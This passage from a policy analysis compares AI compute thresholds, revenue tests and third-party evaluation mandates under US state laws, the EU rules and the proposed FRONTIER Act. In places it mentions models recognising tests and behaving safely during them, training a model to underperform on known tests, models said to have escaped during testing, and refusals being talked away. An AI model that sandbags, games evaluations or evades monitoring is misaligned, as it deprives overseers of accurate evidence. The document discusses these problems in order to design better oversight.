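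The list ends around mid-2025, so both counts are almost certainly too low now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The closest thing to a current count of firms is 陈's list of five that would meet the thresholds in the leaked Anthropic draft. The gap between five and 12 suggests how much a law's other conditions can matter.

### Compute as a first filter

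*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for using compute. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, and nobody can train a model without it. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider could check the compute a developer reports. Large training runs are also expensive enough that a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Pistillo and colleagues want the threshold to trigger a closer look, not to count as proof that a model is dangerous.

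The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, so the law can require it to secure the model during training. No one can use a capability test to determine whether the law applies until there is a model to test. By then a thief may have stolen the model, or it may have escaped, as OpenAI's models did during testing.

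The same paper raises a serious problem for any single compute threshold. Developers can improve a finished model with better prompting, software tools and further training, and the gain can equal a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations might perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. A regulator who thought that danger began at 10^26 and wanted to allow for the largest gain would have to set the threshold at about 3 × 10^24, which would cover many more harmless models.

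### Drift

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then:

**Compute needed after t years = compute needed now / r^t**

Estimates of r vary widely. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, while *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of threefold to sixtyfold gains a year. The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today. The last column assumes a gaming chip that does 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year.

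| Fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Until one gaming chip could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 16 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | About 20 years |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 9 years |
| Sixtyfold a year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 2.5 years |

At the threefold rate, a developer in late 2028 could match the ability of a model trained with 10^26 operations today using about 10^25, the EU's threshold. At the sixtyfold rate, regulating by compute would soon stop working, because gaming computers could train such models and officials can't monitor them all. The higher rates may overstate the danger from small labs, since some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

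A regulator could try to correct for drift by counting "effective compute", much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues point out that nobody agrees on how to calculate it. Estimates differ so much that an automatic adjustment could easily be worse than none. It would be safer for officials to test models just below the threshold every few months and move the threshold when the results change.

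A fixed threshold also covers more harmless models over time. Chips get cheaper, so more firms can afford 10^26 operations, and an old, inefficient model stays covered even when a newer one below the threshold outperforms it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism seems right for a threshold that nobody can change, but less so for one that officials review often.

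### Compute spent when a model is used

None of the threshold laws Ansari reviewed places a duty on computation after training. Yet a model often does better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. According to Ansari, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the developer compensates with more computation during use.

Suppose a small model finds a working way into a computer system once in every 100 attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. An attacker can check automatically whether a break-in has worked, so failures waste little time, whereas each failed attempt to grow a pathogen may take weeks in a laboratory. Training compute is therefore probably a worse guide to hacking risk than to biological risk.

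Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, as an early example. It answered better when it had longer to reason, and the much smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. They think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

### Training on another model's outputs

*Distillation* means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that the smaller model picks up many of the larger one's abilities. Suppose a start-up pays for access to the trillion-parameter model and uses it to generate five trillion tokens of worked answers. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^25 operations in all. The start-up then trains a 200-billion-parameter model on the answers, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations and costs about $8 million at the earlier price.

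The EU's rule includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, so it would probably count 1.6 × 10^25 operations and cover the start-up. The American laws mention the training run and later modifications but not data generation, so the start-up could report 6 × 10^24 operations and stay well below their threshold.

New York's dropped clause wouldn't have covered this start-up either. Its new model would have counted as a frontier model, but the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. The clause would mainly have covered the small versions that leading labs make of their own large models, so removing it reduced the duties of incumbents more than those of newcomers.

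### The open-weight gap

Drift matters more if other developers catch up quickly and publish their weights. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

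Raschka used general benchmark scores, which don't measure danger directly. The gap seems to be wider for hacking. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which is still short compared with the time it takes to change a law.

Suppose a closed model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and an open-weight developer matches it six months later using the best methods. At the threefold rate, the second developer needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, still above the American threshold. At the sixtyfold rate, it needs about 2.6 × 10^25, and only the EU's threshold would cover its model. Anyone could then download the weights, remove the safeguards and add as much computation during use as they could afford.

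### The FRONTIER Act's update clause

The Under Secretary must match the FRONTIER Act's thresholds to the hazard but can only raise them. If a model trained with compute below the thresholds could help a novice grow a pathogen, only Congress could bring it under the Act. The bill would also stop states from covering that model with their own audit or disclosure duties.

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. Any change takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

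Raising the compute threshold would mostly spare smaller developers, making it easier for them to enter the market. Suppose the leading companies train models with 5 × 10^27 operations and three smaller labs use 3 × 10^26. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, the Act would still cover the leading companies but no longer cover the smaller labs.

The power to raise the money thresholds could help incumbents. A company with $30 billion in revenue over three years would fall out of the top tier if that tier's revenue test rose from $5 billion to $50 billion, and it would no longer need an IVO to judge its safeguards. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary must also consider how a change would affect the companies required to retain an IVO, but the text doesn't mention the effect on entrants.

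There is a reasonable case for letting an agency raise a compute threshold but not lower it. This stops the agency from extending its own reach without Congress, and it lets developers that stay below the threshold plan with confidence. It also lets the agency correct the most predictable error, that cheaper computing will bring harmless models under the law.

Letting officials lower the threshold would burden entrants fairly little, however, because a developer that meets only the compute test mainly has to file reports. Congress could require published test results and 180 days' notice before any reduction. Some small firms would have more to do than under the present clause, and reports alone can prevent only some of the harm. But officials would hear about a dangerous model that they could miss now.

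### Testing capabilities instead

The Senate text's capability trigger is closer to the hazard than a count of operations, but Pistillo and colleagues list problems with capability tests. Evaluators have no standard method, small changes in a test's wording can alter the score, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test.

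Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in its models if finding one brings it under the law. The public still depends heavily on developers' own research into what their models can do, so a law that discouraged this research could leave everyone knowing less about the hazard.

Using compute to choose which models to test avoids much of this trouble, because a developer can't escape the test by staying ignorant. Suppose 100 models exceed a low compute threshold. A quick test costs $100,000 per model, and 15 models do badly enough to need a full evaluation, which costs $3 million per model. The total is $55 million, compared with $300 million for fully evaluating all 100. The saving is worthwhile only if the quick test rarely clears a dangerous model.

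Some models need their own threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data and 10^26 for other models. Such a rule could reach the specialised biology models that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. But Pistillo and colleagues cite a finding that a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence and still avoid the lower threshold by adding enough other text, because the model would no longer be trained "mainly" on biological data.

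### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, regardless of which models they train. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

Some dangers have little to do with any one model. Someone might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or dozens of small models might together do what none could do alone. A duty on the company can cover all of these. It also avoids arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one, since the company could report regularly on everything it trains or runs.

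A spending test would also cover well-funded labs that sell little or nothing, which California's revenue test excludes and the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier. New York's legislators first chose to measure spending on compute because most AI developers don't yet have significant revenue, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, any evasion would be obvious.

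They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good solution. If open-weight models really are only months behind, the objection matters more now than when they wrote in July 2025. A group that spent $30 million adapting a downloaded model would be far below their threshold. A compute threshold might also miss the group, unless the original developer's training compute counted toward it.

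The developer that publishes a model's weights is often the last company that a law can easily reach. It should therefore test what others could make the model do after modifying it, as well as how the model behaves at release.

### Do thresholds protect incumbents?

For now, a high threshold mostly exempts entrants. A firm that can't spend about $140 million on a single training run won't reach 10^26 operations, and in California and New York the heavier duties also apply only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint that these laws crush small start-ups is therefore wrong for nearly all such firms.

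The charge of protecting incumbents could become more accurate if nobody raises the threshold. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the $140 million training run would cost about $69 million after two years and $34 million after four. California's revenue test would still limit a small firm's duties, but the EU has no such test. At today's prices, 10^25 operations cost only about $14 million, and every developer whose model exceeds that number faces the EU's systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption. The charge is therefore strongest against the EU's threshold, although the Commission can raise it.

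A threshold can also favour newcomers over incumbents. The start-up that distilled a large model could sell a similar model without the duties its supplier bears. That helps competition if the small model is harmless, but if it kept the large model's dangerous abilities, the law would give an advantage to the firm that regulators most needed to inspect.

### Verdicts

| Kind of line | Verdict | Change |
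|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold that officials can move both ways (EU) | Narrow | Release a model from the heavier duties if it passes a short danger test |
| Compute threshold that only legislators can move (California, New York) | Strengthen | Let a state agency move it either way on published test results |
| Compute threshold that officials can only raise (FRONTIER Act) | Strengthen | Allow reductions with 180 days' notice, for the reporting duties only |
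| Revenue test (California, New York) | Strengthen | Apply the heavier duties above $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI spending |
| Spending test for whole companies (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Keep | Use it for security and in-house risks, alongside a compute threshold |
| Capability test as the only trigger (Senate text) | Replace the mechanism | Use compute to choose which models to test |
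| Threshold for distilled models (dropped in New York) | Gather more evidence | Have a government institute test by June 2027 whether distilled models keep the original's dangerous abilities |

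## Applying the tests to evaluation mandates

A threshold determines whether a law applies to a developer, but somebody still has to find out whether the developer's models are dangerous. Evaluation mandates give part of that job to outsiders. The words "evaluation" and "audit" cover three different duties, and people can easily credit a bill that imposes one of them with the benefits of another.

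| Duty | Question | What it could reveal | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's abilities | What can this model do? | The model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen | The developer, by holding the model back, or an official who can halt its release |
| Auditing compliance | Did the firm follow its own safety policy? | Staff skipped a test that the policy required | The firm's managers, or a prosecutor if the law makes the policy binding |
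| Judging adequacy | Are the firm's safeguards good enough? | An attacker can talk the model out of its refusals in an afternoon | An official who can demand better safeguards, since the firm may have kept every promise it made |

Illinois's SB 315 requires a compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act requires one from large developers and adds an adequacy judgement for very large ones. Neither law prescribes a particular test. Both require developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they use outsiders to assess dangerous capabilities, so much of the testing depends on what each developer writes. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires testing but attaches no consequence to a bad result.

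### Whether evaluations detect the hazard

Some of the best public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. It has reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which includes a long section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. The section makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, one of which is that *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be more common than the company believes.

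In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR responded to that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

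An assurance that a model is safe because it is weak ends when the developer trains a stronger one, and a yearly audit might not cover the new model for months. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

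Doubts about a method matter most when the result is reassuring. Suppose there are 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, and a test fails 30 of the dangerous ones and 19 of the safe ones. Of the 951 that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2%. If some of the dangerous models detect the test and behave safely during it, so that 40 pass instead of 20, the share rises to about 4%. Since 5% of all the models were dangerous, a pass is then only weak evidence that a model is safe.

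An evaluator's access also affects what it can find. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

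Anthropic has since offered more, announcing that six METR staff could use its internal systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

But wider access didn't mean that the public saw more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that the redactions mattered, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

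Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and training may only have taught models to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can spot an evaluator who is too lenient with a company.

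Evaluators can test more directly whether AI helps novices produce a pathogen by giving them a model and observing how they do. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and others only the internet, and the tasks resembled steps in producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, so the models gave no detectable help overall, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The results came out in early 2026, and much stronger models were on sale by the end of that year. A mandate based on such trials would therefore always rely on results from older models.

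### What evaluations cost and who can do them

Evaluators rarely publish prices, so any estimate of a mandate's cost is partly guesswork. Automated tests can be cheap. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton, spent about $40,000 in 2025 on more than 21,000 test runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, which measured general skills such as coding rather than dangerous capabilities. Tests with human participants cost much more. If each of 153 novices worked for 100 hours at $25 an hour, wages alone would be about $380,000.

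Judging adequacy mostly takes skilled people's time. Suppose six embedded evaluators cost $500,000 each a year, for a total of $3 million. A firm at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier averages about $1.7 billion in revenue a year, so it would spend about 0.2% of its revenue on them.

The Act's compliance audit could be a greater burden because it also covers smaller firms. A $2 million audit would cost a firm at the bottom of the large tier about 12% of its yearly revenue, though that is only 0.6% of its AI spending. In Illinois, where the audit applies only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue, the same fee would be at most 0.4% of revenue.

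Qualified evaluators seem scarcer than money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so one organisation examined four of the five companies that would probably meet the thresholds in Anthropic's leaked draft. A few other groups, such as Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, specialise in particular dangers. No official register shows how many people could do this work.

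*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Accountants with similar ties might have to step aside from an audit.

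METR's blunt October review suggests that the ties haven't made it uncritical. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public text. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while an AI company can dismiss its evaluators. Congress could fix that by statute, though it would find it harder to produce qualified evaluators who have no friends in the industry.

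### Who chooses, pays and licenses the evaluator

| | FRONTIER Act's IVOs | Leaked Anthropic draft | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the outsider judges** | Whether safeguards are adequate | Models and practices, for catastrophic risk | Whether the developer obeys the law's framework and disclosure rules |
| **Who chooses** | The developer, from licensed bodies | Apparently the developer | The developer |
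| **Who pays** | Apparently the developer, under funding rules still to be written | Apparently the developer | The developer, but never according to the result |
| **Who licenses** | The Under Secretary | Nobody; evaluators certify themselves | Nobody, though auditors must show competence |

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock's objection to the leaked draft. Bullock expects that, without standards or licences, auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

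The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) deals with part of this problem by barring the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and banning any payment that depends on the audit's results. The FRONTIER Act has the same rules for its compliance audit. But an auditor still wants to keep the client. If the audit pays $2 million a year, the auditor hopes for five more years of work, and a harsh report raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, writing that report costs the auditor about $4 million in expected fees.

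Evidence from another industry supports Bullock. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. A smokestack reading is also much easier to recheck than an opinion about safeguards.

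There is still a good case for having developers pay. The firms that create the risk then bear the cost of checking it, and the evaluators' budget doesn't depend on Congress, which might leave a public testing office understaffed. To keep developers from choosing their own evaluators, an agency could hire and assign them using a fund that developers pay into through a levy. Anthropic's June framework suggested random assignment, so the company evidently knew of the remedy.

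Anthropic's replies to critics have dealt mostly with preemption, and Anthony Cimino left some of the draft's other problems to future proposals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better, and defended its overall record by listing safety measures that had cost it money. As reported, neither man explained why evaluators should certify themselves. A defender could say that self-certification lets evaluations begin before the government has built a licensing office. That would justify it for a year or two, but not permanently.

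Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, an applicant to become an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. A licensed IVO reports on its client at least every six months and sends each report to the client and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes an unfavourable report hard to suppress. It loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

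The Act's "acceptable" standard is looser than it sounds because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that valued a model's benefits at $200 billion could accept $150 billion in expected catastrophic losses. Two honest IVOs could see the same test results and disagree because one was more optimistic about the economy.

The Act also leaves a gap after an IVO finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. The penalties in this part of the Act cover failures such as not retaining an IVO, denying it access or not answering it, but they don't cover inadequate safeguards themselves. The Secretary can halt a model if the danger is imminent, but the response to a serious weakness that poses no imminent danger depends on rules the Under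 Secretary would still have to write.

That gap matters in Burnat and Davidson's model, where an audit reduces harm only through the penalty that follows. If the evidence-based penalty is zero and the company faces no other liability, it does nothing, even when the audit is perfect. The model also assumes that the company doesn't control the auditor, and neither the leaked draft nor Illinois guarantees such independence.

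In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without "truly independent verification" and records made as events happen.

**Illinois's audits.** The consequences of the audits are less of a problem than their narrow scope and officials' limited access to the results. Auditors check only compliance, so a lax framework passes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and state officials who ask for the report are entitled only to the redacted version under the audit clause. Another clause protects unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests. The drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the audit clause gives officials no way to demand them.

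The Illinois audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, so Illinois could provide the first real evidence of what audits cost and what they find. But if Congress passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it might preempt the Illinois requirement before any audit took place.

### Whether licensing would create incumbent evaluators

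A licence keeps out unqualified evaluators, but it can also protect the licensed ones from competition. In credit rating, official recognition limited competition without making the agencies strict. The US Securities and Exchange Commission began recognising certain rating agencies in 1975, and many financial rules came to rely on their ratings. At the start of 2003 only three recognised agencies remained. Congress opened up the process in 2006, yet the same three, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, still account for about 95% of ratings. Bond issuers pay for those ratings, and many top-rated mortgage securities failed in the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

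The FRONTIER Act could repeat some of this. Licensed IVOs would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, and unlicensed evaluators would not. The timing is a bigger worry, because the duty to retain an IVO would take effect a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. Five developers might then have only one or two IVOs to hire from, and those IVOs could charge almost anything.

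The Act includes some protection for newcomers. An IVO may subcontract part of an assessment, so a small group of biologists could take part without a licence, though it would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on barriers to entry and on the IVOs' independence. Congress could go further and start the countdown only when three unconnected IVOs had capacity. That would delay adequacy judgements, perhaps by years, and compliance audits would be the main outside check in the meantime.

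### Toy testing

American toy law shows how a rule requiring outside testing can address a real hazard and still favour the largest company it covers. In 2007 Mattel, the biggest American toymaker, recalled millions of toys, some because of lead paint and many more because children could swallow small magnets. Congress responded in 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which tightened the limits on lead and required outside laboratories to test products made for children aged 12 or under.

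The law let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory also needed procedures to shield its results from pressure by managers. Any company could apply, but few small toymakers own a laboratory. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's. That same year Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty over the lead paint.

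Small makers had already begun to protest. The Handmade Toy Alliance, a group they formed in late 2008, said that laboratories were charging as much as $4,000 to test one toy. That figure comes from campaigners, and testing a simple toy may have cost far less. But at that price, a test would add $20 to the cost of each toy for a woodworker who made 200 copies, and two cents for a company that made 200,000. The commission postponed many of the testing requirements in early 2009.

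In August 2011 Congress eased the law, with only two votes against in the House. A company with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue from consumer products could skip some outside tests on any product if it made no more than 7,500 units of it a year. It still had to obey the lead limits and get outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead in paint and small parts that could choke a child. Later that year the commission also issued rules letting makers rely on tests of components, so a woodworker could buy paint that the supplier had already had tested.

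The commission counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year and 34 in 2011, and recalls over lead fell from 19 to 4. The testing rule can't account for the whole decline, because the limits on lead became stricter over the same years and the commission had postponed part of the testing. The 2011 changes probably did little to reduce safety, since they kept the most important outside tests. If so, the original rule was a dominated design for very small makers. That doesn't show that Mattel wanted to hurt small makers, and its laboratories may have tested toys well.

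Legislators can't simply copy the small-batch exemption into AI law. A woodworker who sells 200 toys can harm roughly 200 children, but a start-up with 200 customers could still help one of them release a pathogen. The component rule is more useful. A start-up that adapts an evaluated model could rely on the original developer's tests and pay only to test what its changes might have affected, such as whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

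A toy laboratory can also measure lead in parts per million, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. If Mattel's laboratory had passed a toxic toy, the commission could have caught the error with a single test. Nobody can yet check an AI company's evaluation of its own model that easily, so the case for letting developers use in-house evaluators is weaker than it was for toys.

### Evaluations as a substitute for regulation

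In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) object more broadly that companies can use safety practices, including evaluations and alignment techniques, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. If they are right, a law that orders more evaluations may let companies look regulated while they still set the standards.

The leaked draft fits this argument well, because it would displace state safety laws in exchange for reviews by evaluators who are not held to any public standard. Even the stricter laws draw on industry practice. Illinois requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the FRONTIER Act has similar wording. If the leading companies all skip a test, the industry consensus could come to exclude it.

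The argument is less convincing against evaluation mandates in general. An IVO that needs a government licence and reports to an official isn't voluntary self-governance. Regulators also need measurements before they can write stricter rules, just as Congress couldn't have enforced a limit on lead without a way to measure it. And evaluation can produce evidence that a company would rather not see. For example, critics of Anthropic can now quote METR's doubts about its methods.

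A company's behaviour can help distinguish the two cases. Yew and Judge's reading is more plausible if the company supports evaluations only when they come with preemption and carry no consequences, and less plausible if it supports evaluations that can stop a release.

### Verdicts

The three designs put little burden on new AI companies because they mostly cover large developers. Their main fault is that they are weak. The draft's self-certification is also nearly dominated by an alternative in which a government office assigns evaluators at random from the same self-certified list, which could be done at almost no extra cost to a developer.

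| Design | Verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act's IVOs** | Strengthen | Make a developer fix any weakness an IVO reports, unless it persuades the Under Secretary in writing that it needn't. Have the Under Secretary assign IVOs |
| **Leaked draft's self-certified evaluators** | Replace the mechanism | Let Commerce set minimum standards for evaluators and assign them at random, with developers paying into a common fund |
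| **Illinois's annual audits** | Strengthen | Give state officials the unredacted report, and have auditors say whether the framework would catch a model that could cause the harms the law defines |
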